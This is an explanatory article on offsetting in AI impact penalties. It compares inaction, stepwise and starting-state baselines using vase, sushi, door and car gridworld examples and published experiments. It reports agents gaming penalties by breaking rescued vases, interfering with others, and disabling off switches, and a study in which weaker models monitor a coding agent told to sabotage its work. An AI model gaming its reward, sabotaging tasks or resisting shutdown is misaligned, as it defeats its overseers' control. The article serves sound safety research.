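# Offsetting in impact measures: creating a hazard in order to earn credit for removing it

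## What an impact penalty measures, and where credit can come from

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an agent's task reward, and it grows with the agent's effect on the world. AI safety researchers study these penalties because agents can change more of their surroundings than their task requires. One problem they have found involves a robot that is rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt and penalized for as long as the world differs from one in which it did nothing. The robot can do best by saving the vase, collecting the reward and then destroying the vase, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. Another problem is that a robot rewarded each time it averts a danger can do best by creating a danger and then removing it.

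### Why designers add a penalty

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and it has no incentive to protect anything the reward function leaves out. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave what became the standard example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. They asked whether a designer could prevent this without listing everything the robot should leave alone. Researchers call this the side-effects problem.

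Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward the designer really wants into a task part and an environment part. The task part is fairly easy to write, since the designer built the agent for that task. The environment part is harder because it has to cover everything else that could go wrong. But people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes can serve as a rough substitute for the environment part.

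Why a charge and not a prohibition? Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare a vase standing on the shortest path across a room with the eggs in an omelette. Both breakages are irreversible, and a rule against irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however much anybody wanted it. A penalty leaves room for a trade. In their general form the agent, on taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, receives

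r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

where r is the task reward, b is the baseline (the state with which the actual state is compared), d is the deviation measure (the formula that turns the difference into a number) and β sets how much the penalty weighs. With a suitable β the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase and does not outweigh the reward for the omelette.

A suitable β has to be found by trial. Krakovna and colleagues searched values from 0.1 to 300 separately for each of their test environments. If β is too low, the side effects come back. Lindner and colleagues point out that if it is too high, the agent gets less of its task done or stops acting at all. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. The offsetting problem,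 however, comes mostly from b and d.

### Three baselines

The simplest choice of b is the state of the world when the agent started up. This is the starting-state baseline.

The other two baselines use a no-op, the action of doing nothing for one time step, which Krakovna and colleagues treat as having the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. Under the inaction baseline, b is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, b is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, so b includes the effects of all its earlier actions.

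Suppose an agent moves a chair at step 3 and it is now step 10. In the starting state, the chair is in its old place and the clock shows the old time. In the inaction baseline, the chair is also in its old place, but the clock shows the current time. In the stepwise baseline, the chair is where the agent put it. The agent therefore incurs a penalty for the chair at every step from step 3 onward under the inaction baseline, but only once under the stepwise baseline.

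*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) interprets each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit its owners. The starting-state baseline assumes that someone has already set the world in order. The inaction baseline assumes that processes under way at the start will set it in order if left alone. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes keep readjusting to what the agent does.

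The baseline is still not a target. Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), told a reader in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the baseline marks what happens by default and is used to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same distinction between a reference point for measuring impact and a reference value for judging performance.

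### Two ways to measure deviation

An obvious measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Its serious flaw is that the agent gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because a single irreversible action makes the baseline unreachable and raises the penalty to its maximum.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, looks at all states instead of one. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x: the largest expected value, over all ways of acting, of γ raised to the number of steps the trip takes, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. Then

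RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

where the sum runs over all |S| states x of the environment. For each state the agent pays for any loss of reachability against the baseline. The "max" cuts gains off at zero, and this is why the literature speaks of a truncated difference. If γ is exactly 1, distance stops mattering and only irreversible losses count.

Turner and colleagues generalised this to attainable utility. In place of "can the agent reach state x?" they take a set of N auxiliary reward functions, which may be random and need not resemble what the designer wants, and ask how much of each the agent could collect if it tried. Writing Vᵢ(s) for the most it could collect of reward i from state s on, the measure in Krakovna and colleagues' notation is

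AU(s; b) = (1/N) · Σᵢ | Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s) |

This is an absolute difference, so it penalizes the agent for gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalized gains with shutdown in mind, although nobody minds an agent that becomes better able to do what its owners want. Suppose an agent predicts that its owners will switch it off if it does nothing. If it hides, it keeps its ability to collect every auxiliary reward. That is a gain over the default, so a penalty on losses alone would not count it. Krakovna and colleagues found the predicted pattern in an environment with an off switch that the agent could disable. Under the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for decreases disabled the switch, while agents penalized for all differences left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues also note that penalizing gains hinders desirable change.

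### The sushi belt, and what it did to the starting-state baseline

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one of them, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every move, and a hungry person eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. Passing through the square with the sushi takes the dish off the belt, but the agent can reach the goal in the same number of steps by avoiding that square.

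Once the person eats the sushi, every state that contains it is out of reach. Under the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized for that loss even though it didn't cause it, and it can avoid the penalty by taking the dish away from the diner. Researchers call this interference, meaning that the agent departs from the default course of events to reduce its penalty rather than to do its task (a later section defines the term formally). On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is taking the sushi, agents with a starting-state penalty scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the penalty made the behaviour worse here. Agents with either of the inaction baselines scored close to 1, because the person also eats the sushi in the comparison world.

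The researchers call their toy environment a proof of concept, but the argument does not depend on it. Turner and colleagues make the same argument with the moving hands of a clock, and any world with other people in it has more examples. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, drop the starting-state baseline from their review after a paragraph, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) passes over it for the same reason. The remaining dispute is between the two inaction baselines. The rescued-vase trick arises under the one that runs from the start, and the stepwise baseline is the usual remedy.

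The stepwise baseline, however, can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the broken vase is already part of the default. Vika uses this example to explain the inaction rollout, a simulated future in which the agent does nothing from a given state on. The designer compares a rollout from the actual state with one from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the first, so the penalty applies as soon as the agent drops it.

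The size of the correction can be large. Turner and colleagues work through a case in which an agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. A comparison one step ahead gives a penalty of 1 for disabling it at once, because after a single no-op the agent could still disable it on the next step. A comparison with actual shutdown gives 1/(1−γ), which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 that they used in their experiments. They compare the rollouts at a single later time. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a discounted average over the whole rollout, which they call the rollout value:

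RVₓ(s) = (1−γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · Vₓ(the state after k no-ops from s)

with k running from zero upward. Effects that come late then count for less, but none falls outside the window.

### Three sources of credit

An agent can gain from undoing or averting something in three ways, and arguments about offsetting go wrong when they run them together.

One source of credit is relief from a running penalty. Under the inaction baseline, an agent is penalized for a change at every step for as long as the change lasts. Suppose saving the vase earns a reward of 50, a saved vase incurs a penalty of 3 per step, and 15 steps remain. Leaving the vase alone will add 45 in penalties, which the agent can avoid by destroying it. The agent earns no reward for the destruction itself. Because relief requires an existing penalty, it gives an agent no reason to make a change merely in order to undo it.

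A signed measure works differently. It charges the agent for making things worse and pays it for making them better, so the penalty term can itself become income. One published term has this arithmetic, the distance-impact penalty of Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*. As Naiff and Goel write it, the charge at each step is

γ · (new distance from the baseline) − (old distance from the baseline)

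which is negative, and so a payment, when the agent moves back towards the baseline. Add up the discounted charges over an episode and each step's new distance cancels against the next step's old distance. If the agent starts at the baseline, what remains after T steps is γᵀ times the final distance. Griffin and colleagues prove that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. A detour out and back nets nothing. Their term pays for return to the baseline, whether or not the return is an improvement; a signed measure of harm would pay only for improvement.

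The remaining source of credit is the task reward, which is separate from the penalty. A designer may write a task reward that the agent collects each time there is a rescue. The textbook section *13.10 Social Impact* has the plainest example, a robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and might earn most by making messes to clean. Because the reward is given for an event, the agent can collect it again whenever it can recreate the conditions for that event.

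Relative reachability and attainable utility penalties are never negative, so the only credit they can give is relief from a penalty the agent is already incurring. Truncation keeps relative reachability from going below zero, and the absolute value does the same for attainable utility. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner proves that a closely related attainable-utility distance is a metric, which also cannot be negative. In a deterministic world, an agent that does nothing matches either inaction baseline and incurs a penalty of exactly zero, the lowest possible. A staged hazard, meaning one the agent creates or lets arise so that it can earn credit for removing it, therefore cannot produce a net gain from these penalties alone. If an agent with such a penalty gains by staging a hazard, the gain comes from the task reward.

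*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) is only an apparent exception. It adds a positive reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks, but caps that reward at what an agent that had done nothing could achieve. In a deterministic world, the agent's reward for each future task is the smaller of its own value and the baseline's. This is equivalent to a penalty plus a constant, and the paper shows that it creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

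The same property can also make an impact penalty discourage beneficial side effects. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent running a chemical plant that finds a way to sequester carbon dioxide at no extra cost while doing its other work. The agent should do this, but an impact penalty would discourage it. Anyone who wants the agent to gain by making the world safer has to reward it for doing so, through either a signed measure or the task reward.

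### Hazard level

To tell whether such credit would give an agent a reason to create hazards in order to remove them, we need a measure of how dangerous a state is. Let the hazard level H(s) be the total expected harm, including harm already done, if the agent does nothing from state s on. If a stove is leaking gas and has a 50% chance of causing a fire with damage of 100, then H = 50. If the agent closes the valve, H drops to 0.

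H has to include harm already done, because otherwise it would fall to 0 once the house had burned down, and the ruin would count as a danger removed. With that harm included, H goes to 100 if the fire breaks out and to 0 if it does not, so the average is still 50. In general, while the agent does nothing, H may change by chance but its expected value does not, so any expected change in H at a given step is due to the agent's action. The closest published measure is the rollout value of Krakovna and colleagues, which is also computed over a future of no-ops. But it takes a discounted average of what the agent could still attain at each point in that future, whereas H adds up harm without discounting.

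Suppose an agent starts where H = 0, opens a valve so that the leak will do harm of 1 some steps later, waits a step, and closes the valve in time to prevent the harm. The deviation is the difference in H, β = 1, and there is no discounting. Doing nothing throughout would score 0 in every row of this table.

| Term | Opens valve | Waits | Closes valve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline, truncated or absolute | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
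| Stepwise baseline with rollouts, absolute | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts, truncated | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Signed measure | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Task reward of 5 for each leak closed, no penalty | 0 | 0 | +5 | +5 |

Only the task reward gives the agent a net gain from the round trip. The agent still gains when the task reward is combined with any of the other terms at β = 1, since 5 exceeds every penalty in the table. A designer could raise β until the round trip left the agent with a net loss under the non-negative penalties, but not under the signed measure, because its total over the round trip is zero.

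## The case for comparing each action with doing nothing

An agent may rescue a vase and then destroy it to escape an ongoing penalty. Turner et al. and Krakovna et al. both attribute this behavior to the inaction baseline. They hold that the agent should be penalized for a change once, when it makes the change. Turner et al. introduced the stepwise baseline to do this, and Krakovna et al. adopted it in the 2019 revision of their paper.

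### The vase on the conveyor belt

The standard example is a gridworld that Krakovna and colleagues call Vase. A belt carries a vase to the right, and the vase breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The designer wants the agent to do that and then stay put.

Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, the rescue earns a single reward of 50, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step at which the vase's situation differs from the baseline. (The episode length and reward come from the experiment, while the penalty is a round number for illustration.) The agent takes the vase off the belt at step 3, so the difference first appears at step 4.

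Under the inaction baseline, the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks in the comparison world, but stays whole in the actual world. If the agent stays put, it receives a penalty of 1 at each of the 17 steps from 4 to 20 and finishes with a total of 33.

Now suppose the agent puts the vase back near the end of the belt, and the vase has broken by step 8. From then on, both worlds contain a broken vase, so the agent is penalized only at steps 4 to 7. It keeps the reward of 50 because that was for taking the vase off the belt, and nothing in the reward function takes it away. The agent finishes with 46, which is 13 more than it would get by leaving the vase safe.

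The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. At step 3, taking the vase off the belt leads to a different future from doing nothing, so the agent gets a penalty of 1. At step 4 the vase is already off the belt and the agent stands still, which is the same as doing nothing, so there is no penalty. The same is true of every later step, and the agent finishes with 49. If it puts the vase back, that action has its own effect and adds another penalty of 1.

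| After the rescue, the agent | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| stays put | 50 − 17 = 33 | 50 − 1 = 49 |
| puts the vase back | 50 − 4 = 46 | 50 − 2 = 48 |

Changing the penalty weight does not fix the inaction baseline, because the vase breaks at every weight above zero. Suppose each penalized step subtracts β instead of 1. The agent's total is then 50 − 17β if it stays put and 50 − 4β if it puts the vase back, which is larger for every positive β. Once β passes 12.5, even four penalized steps outweigh the reward, so the agent leaves the vase on the belt from the start.

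The problem gets worse in longer episodes, because each extra step adds 1 to the penalty for a lasting rescue and nothing to the penalty for one that the agent reverses. In an episode of 100 steps, a lasting rescue would bring 50 − 97 = −47, less than the 0 the agent gets for never touching the vase. The agent would still rescue the vase, but only because it can break it afterwards. The stepwise totals stay at 49 and 48 however long the episode runs.

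Offsetting is not limited to rescues. Turner and colleagues mention a factory robot that builds a car and immediately takes it apart. Whenever a task produces a lasting change and the agent receives its reward all at once, the penalty for differing from the inaction baseline continues after the agent has received the reward.

### Why paying once removes the incentive

Krakovna and colleagues explain that the remedy works because the agent receives the penalty for a change in the same step as the reward for it. The agent can weigh the two against each other once, and no penalty remains for it to avoid later.

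Turner and colleagues add that doing nothing never costs anything under the stepwise baseline. Their penalty makes this easy to see. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the most the agent could collect of auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and acted as well as possible from then on, and write ∅ for the no-op. The penalty for an action is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

If the action is itself the no-op, the two terms are the same and the penalty is zero, whatever the agent did earlier. (Turner and colleagues then divide by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the size of the auxiliary rewards does not matter, and multiply by a weight.)

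One argument for comparing each action with doing nothing does not depend on the vase or belt examples. The penalty is never negative, and in every state the agent can avoid it by standing still, so the agent never needs to act to escape a penalty. Under the inaction baseline, this is true only until the agent makes its first lasting change. After that, standing still can incur a penalty at every step, and undoing the change may lead to the smallest penalty.

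The argument also applies to desirable undoing. A stepwise penalty gives an agent no reason to shut a front door that it left open, and defenders of the inaction baseline emphasize this.

The stepwise baseline also allows for other people's responses to what the agent has done. Suppose the owner finds the rescued vase and puts flowers in it. The inaction baseline compares this with a world in which the vase broke, so the agent is penalized for the flowers as a further difference. Under the stepwise baseline, the vase is already safe in both worlds when the owner finds it, so she puts flowers in it in both. Turner and colleagues say they chose the baseline partly to allow for such responses.

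The 48 in the table depends on inaction rollouts. Without them, a stepwise comparison might penalize the agent for moving the vase and never for destroying it. The agent would still gain nothing by destroying the vase, but the penalty would deter it less if it had some other reason to do so.

### The Vase experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested the argument with tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each state and updates them from experience. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes. The share of random actions fell steadily to zero over the first 9,000 episodes and stayed there for the last 1,000.

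The experiments combined each of the three baselines with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility, and the simpler unreachability, which captures only how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. The measures were tested with discounting (γ = 0.99) and without it (γ = 1), and relative reachability and attainable utility were tested with both truncated and absolute differences. Undiscounted attainable utility was left out because learning did not converge.

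For each penalty, they tried eight weights, kept the one with the best results, and averaged the scores over 20 random seeds. The scores come from a performance function hidden from the agent. In Vase, 1 means the vase ends up safe and 0 means it breaks.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Nothing in the task tempts an agent to break the vase, so any agent that reliably does so has learned it from the penalty. Every penalty with the stepwise baseline performed well, and so did every penalty with the starting-state baseline, since the vase was whole when the agent started. The inaction baseline gave mixed results:

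| Deviation measure, with the inaction baseline | What the agent did after the rescue |
|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Put the vase back |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Left it safe |
| Relative reachability, truncated, discounted | Put the vase back |
| Relative reachability, truncated, undiscounted | Left it safe |
| Relative reachability, absolute, discounted or not | Put the vase back |
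| Attainable utility, truncated, discounted | Left it safe some of the time |
| Attainable utility, absolute, discounted | Put the vase back |

The discounted reachability measures scored 0 even at the best of the eight weights, as the arithmetic with β predicts. Krakovna and colleagues did not expect truncated attainable utility to leave the vase safe, and they attributed its partial success to convergence problems. That success is probably not evidence that the measure resists offsetting.

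The two undiscounted measures passed because they count only irreversible losses. After the rescue, the agent can still put the vase back and let it break, so it can still reach every state it could reach in the comparison world. It can also reach states with an intact vase, but these measures do not count gains. The penalty for the rescue is therefore zero, and the agent cannot lower it by reversing the rescue.

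Discounting reintroduces a small penalty. Suppose the vase has already broken in the comparison world, and the agent would need six steps to bring about the same state. With γ at 0.99, the reachability of that state is about 0.94 for the agent and 1 in the comparison world. The measure penalizes the agent for this gap at every step, and the agent can close the gap by breaking the vase. Using absolute differences causes a separate problem, because the measure then penalizes the agent for still being able to reach states with an intact vase.

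So a designer can keep the inaction baseline and avoid this trick, but the penalty then ignores every change the agent could reverse, which is a considerable drawback. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes as well needs the stepwise baseline. If an agent shuts off a ventilator and could switch it on again, an undiscounted truncated measure gives no penalty until the effects become irreversible. The same measure with the inaction baseline also let the agent disable its off switch in the test described earlier.

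The stepwise baseline looks stronger when the Vase and sushi belt results are considered together. Under relative reachability and attainable utility, the starting-state baseline passed only Vase. The inaction baseline passed the sushi test but failed Vase under most measures. Only the stepwise baseline passed both with every measure tested. The choice of baseline made no difference in another environment, where the agent should avoid pushing a box into a corner. Relative reachability and attainable utility passed with all three baselines, and unreachability failed with all three.

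### The Offset experiment

Turner and colleagues ran their own version of the vase world, called Offset. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving down twice, which pushes the vase off the belt before it reaches the eastern wall and disappears. If the agent then offsets by putting the vase back, the experimenters deduct 2 from a performance score that the agent does not see, so it scores −1 instead of the 1 it would have scored by leaving the vase alone.

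Offset is one of five gridworlds in the study. In the other four, the agent should not push a crate into a corner (Options), bump into a person pacing back and forth (Damage), disable its off switch (Correction), or stop a pallet on its way to a person (Interference).

The full version of their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), combines the stepwise baseline with absolute differences. They then ran ablations, changing one design choice at a time. Most of the agents were planners that looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. The exceptions were an ordinary Q-learning agent with no penalty and a model-free AUP agent. The model-free agent learned everything from experience over 6,000 episodes and compared each action with a single no-op instead of a rollout. The AUP agents measured impact with 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards.

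| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP (stepwise, absolute) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP penalizing decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability (inaction, decreases only) | pass | pass | fail | **fail** | pass |
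| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Q-learning, no penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence in either paper, because the two agents differ only in their baseline and Offset is the only environment where their results differ. Like Krakovna and colleagues, Turner and colleagues trace the failure to the running penalty. The agent with no penalty passes Offset, as it did in Vase.

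The result in the relative reachability row depends on which version of the measure is tested. Turner and colleagues tested a discounted version (γ = 0.996) that counted only decreases in reachability and used the inaction baseline. It failed to keep the vase safe, and Krakovna and colleagues found that this kind of version fails too. They also found that the undiscounted, truncated version keeps the vase safe with the same baseline, an exception that Turner and colleagues mention. The two sets of results therefore agree when the same versions are compared.

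The ablation also suggests that relative reachability's way of measuring deviation did not cause its failures, which were only on Correction and Offset. AUP failed Correction when it counted only decreases, and it failed Offset when it used the inaction baseline. Relative reachability had both features. Turner and colleagues therefore expected it to pass all five environments if given a stepwise baseline and absolute differences. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, states this as fact, though it is still an inference from the other rows of the ablation.

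Krakovna and colleagues' experiments confirm part of the prediction. That combination did well in their sushi, vase and box environments. They had no result for it in the off-switch environment, which isn't deterministic, because their method of computing rollouts only works in deterministic environments.

### How far these results reach

These are gridworld results from 2019 and 2020, and nearly all of them rely on perfect models, which a robot in a kitchen does not have. The planners in Turner and colleagues' study had an exact model of what each action would do. Krakovna and colleagues' agents learned from experience, but a perfect simulator computed what would have happened if they had done nothing.

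Model-free AUP passed Offset using values it had learned, so the remedy does not seem to require a simulator in that case. The stepwise comparison may suit learning agents better in general, because an agent can learn what a no-op does from its current state by trying it, but cannot try out a history in which it never acted. However, the model-free agent failed Correction because it lacked a rollout, which requires a model.

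Scale is another limit. Krakovna and colleagues say that exact relative reachability is intractable beyond gridworlds because it requires the reachability between all pairs of states. AUP needs only one learned value function for each auxiliary reward. Turner reports in his thesis that AUP also worked in larger environments adapted from Conway's Game of Life, with little overhead and no loss of task performance.

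The two experiments are also less independent than they appear, because Offset reproduces the Vase world. The evidence that the stepwise baseline stops offsetting therefore comes from one small scenario that two groups implemented separately. I put more weight on the argument that the no-op incurs no penalty, which holds for any non-negative penalty of this form. The experiments mainly confirm that learning and planning agents do find the offsetting strategy when it is available.

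Krakovna and colleagues describe avoiding the incentives they tested as a "bare minimum" for an agent that is both safe and useful, and they do not claim to have solved the side-effects problem. They also note that doing nothing is a poor comparison for a car in motion.

### Later systems that use a stepwise comparison

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* adopts the stepwise baseline for the reasons that Turner and colleagues gave. Its gridworlds are based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. Vats stand on or near its route, and some contain a trapped person. The task reward does not depend on what happens to the vats or people.

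The agent receives two further terms, which both compare an action with doing nothing. The first is a side-effect penalty that counts only losses in the agent's ability to collect random auxiliary rewards. The second, an empathy term, applies the same learned values to the trapped person's position. It rewards the agent when an action improves that person's prospects and penalizes it when an action worsens them.

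The ablation shows why the designers wanted both the side-effect penalty and the empathy term. When an empty vat stood in the way, agents with only the task reward left about 4% of the vats standing, while agents with both extra terms left about 99%. When the vat held a person, agents with the task reward and the side-effect penalty rescued that person in 0.3% of cases, because the penalty made them avoid breaking even occupied vats. Adding the empathy term raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

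In one layout, smashing the occupied vat from the nearest side would also have broken an empty vat next to it. The agent took a longer route and smashed the occupied vat from above, which is good evidence that it weighed the damage of each action. This result is not evidence about offsetting, however, because the agent has nothing it could undo. It can walk, smash or wait, but it cannot mend a vat or put anyone into one, and the trapped person never moves.

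*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* carries the stepwise comparison over to language-model agents. A primary agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score U. A group of overseers, which may be smaller language models, then scores the same actions. In each state s the designer names a baseline action a₀(s), such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. The penalty has the same form as in AUP, with the overseers' scores qᵢ in place of the auxiliary values:

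Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀(s)) |

The system picks the action with the highest U − λΔ. What it calibrates is the weight λ. The user sets a target rate α for violations, and after each action the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight by

λ(next) = λ + η(ℓ − α)

where η is a step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.3, a full violation raises λ by 0.27 and an action without one lowers it by 0.03. Nine clean actions therefore cancel one violation, which is how the system settles at one violation in ten. The paper proves that the average violation rate exceeds the target by at most an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the baseline action never does harm and that every other action gets a penalty above zero, so that a large enough λ always sends the system back to the baseline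 action.

In one of the paper's three sets of experiments, weaker models reviewed a stronger coding agent's work on software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench. The agent sometimes had instructions to sabotage its work. Without oversight, the system accepted sabotaged work in 55% of tasks. With a target of 10%, the rate was 9.7%, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 29% to 15.3%. Four rules for choosing the baseline action all gave rates within about one percentage point of the target.

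The second set used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for unethical choices. These games have no do-nothing option, so the baseline action was whichever available choice had the fewest violations. In one game the rate of avoidable violations fell from 21.5% without oversight to 10.9% at a target of 10%.

The third set compared the method directly with fixed-weight AUP, in a gridworld where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter and the agent did harm by entering occupied squares. At nearly equal violation rates, the calibrated agent earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed-weight agent earned 62. In a 70-step winter run, the fixed-weight agent once stood still for 33 steps in a row. Under the same conditions, the calibrated agent explored almost twice as many squares but did more harm, 55 against 19.

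None of these experiments tests offsetting. They measure how often individual choices cause a violation, so they would detect an agent that finished a job and then undid it only if the undoing itself counted as a violation. The design rules out the incentive behind the vase trick, because the penalty for the baseline action is zero in every state and no penalty can build up over time. If the primary agent's utility scores favoured undoing its work, the design would prevent this only if the overseers noticed a difference between that action and the baseline action, and λ were high enough for the difference to affect the agent's choice.

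## The case for comparing with a world where the agent never acted

An agent that opens a door to leave a house should usually close it. Closing the door is offsetting, since it undoes something the agent did, and a stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to do it. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues used this example to revise the view they had taken a year earlier. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* recommends the inaction baseline, which compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode, and relies on the task reward to stop the agent from undoing what the task achieved.

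Victoria Krakovna explained the change in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. When she wrote the earlier paper, she thought the stepwise baseline was clearly better because it kept the agent from putting the rescued vase back on the belt. She now thinks it rules out good offsetting along with the bad.

### The door, state by state

The agent starts in the house, and its task is to go to the store. It has to open the door to leave, and when it gets outside, a vase in the house is still intact. If the agent does nothing at this point, wind comes in through the open door and knocks the vase over. The vase also breaks before the agent reaches the store if it goes there without closing the door. Closing the door first takes an extra step but keeps the vase intact.

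Krakovna and colleagues give only the states, so suppose that a broken vase counts as a deviation of 10, β is 1, and no other difference counts.

With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, opening the door brings a penalty of 10 because the vase will break if the agent does nothing afterward, but would have stayed whole if the agent had done nothing instead of opening the door. One step later, the comparison starts with the door already open. The vase now breaks whether the agent does nothing or goes to the store, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Closing the door would save the vase, but the penalty can't go below zero, so the agent can't recover the 10 by closing it.

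An absolute difference makes closing the door worse than leaving it open, because saving the vase counts as a change of 10 from the default.

| Penalty | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, truncated | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, absolute | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Inaction baseline, truncated or absolute | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

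In the first row the penalties are equal, so the agent leaves the door open to avoid the extra step. In the last row, the agent compares the world with one in which it never left the house and the vase is whole. It incurs a penalty only if the vase breaks, which it can prevent by closing the door.

The stepwise penalty also deters trips that would do no harm. If going to the store earns 8, the agent gets at most −2 under the stepwise baseline, so it stays home. Under the inaction baseline, it can go out, close the door and keep the 8.

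### Delayed effects against offsetting

In a forum post from the same year, Vika (Krakovna's name on the forum) gives a second example. An agent earns a reward for driving to the end of a straight road. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps rolling by default toward a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The rollout penalizes the agent for the predicted collision at the moment it accelerates. By the time it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so driving on adds no penalty, and Vika expects that the agent would be penalized further for stopping. Stopping is a form of offsetting because it undoes the acceleration, and the agent can't finish the task safely without it.

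She describes the problem as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding bad offsetting. The stepwise baseline includes the effects of each action as soon as the agent has taken it, so the agent is no longer penalized for having rescued a vase or for having set a car rolling towards a pedestrian. Rollouts penalize the agent for the collision in advance, but they don't give it a reason to prevent the collision once the car is moving.

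Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote an early paper on low-impact AI, commented that the example shows that the agent needs to be told more about what things mean, since a dead pedestrian matters and a startled pigeon does not. Vika replied that the deviation measure should make the pedestrian count for more, while the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set up. adamShimi asked whether the agent could compare both braking and driving on with the current state, in which the pedestrian is alive. Alexander Turner answered that he liked this baseline but that it gives an agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown, because the agent is currently on and letting someone switch it off would count as a very large change.

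Another repair is to change the rollout, which assumes that the agent takes one action and then never acts again. Lindner and colleagues point out that such an agent can plan a jump but not the landing, and suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead. In the door example, an agent that planned to close the door would then incur no penalty for opening it. But once it was outside, the stepwise comparison would give it no reason to carry out the plan, because the broken vase would already be the default and closing the door would take an extra step. While still in the house, the agent would have given up some reward to commit itself to closing the door. These preferences are time-inconsistent, a fault Armstrong attributes to the stepwise penalty in another comment on the post.

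### Which effects the agent should keep

Krakovna and colleagues separate good offsetting from bad by asking whether an effect is part of the task's objective. The agent opens the door only to get to the store, and the draught and the broken vase are not part of that objective, so it should close the door. In the conveyor-belt world, the objective is to keep the vase safe, so the agent should leave it safe.

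The distinction applies to effects, and one action can have both kinds. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna, had proposed a test case in which an agent builds a nuclear power plant that also causes pollution. The agent should clean up the pollution and leave the plant standing. A stepwise penalty gives it no reason to clean up, while an inaction baseline gives it a reason to clean up but also to dismantle the plant.

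Krakovna and colleagues would therefore use the inaction baseline, which permits both kinds of offsetting, and rely on the task reward to protect the plant. They think it is reasonable to expect this of the designer, because specifying a task includes saying what it is meant to achieve.

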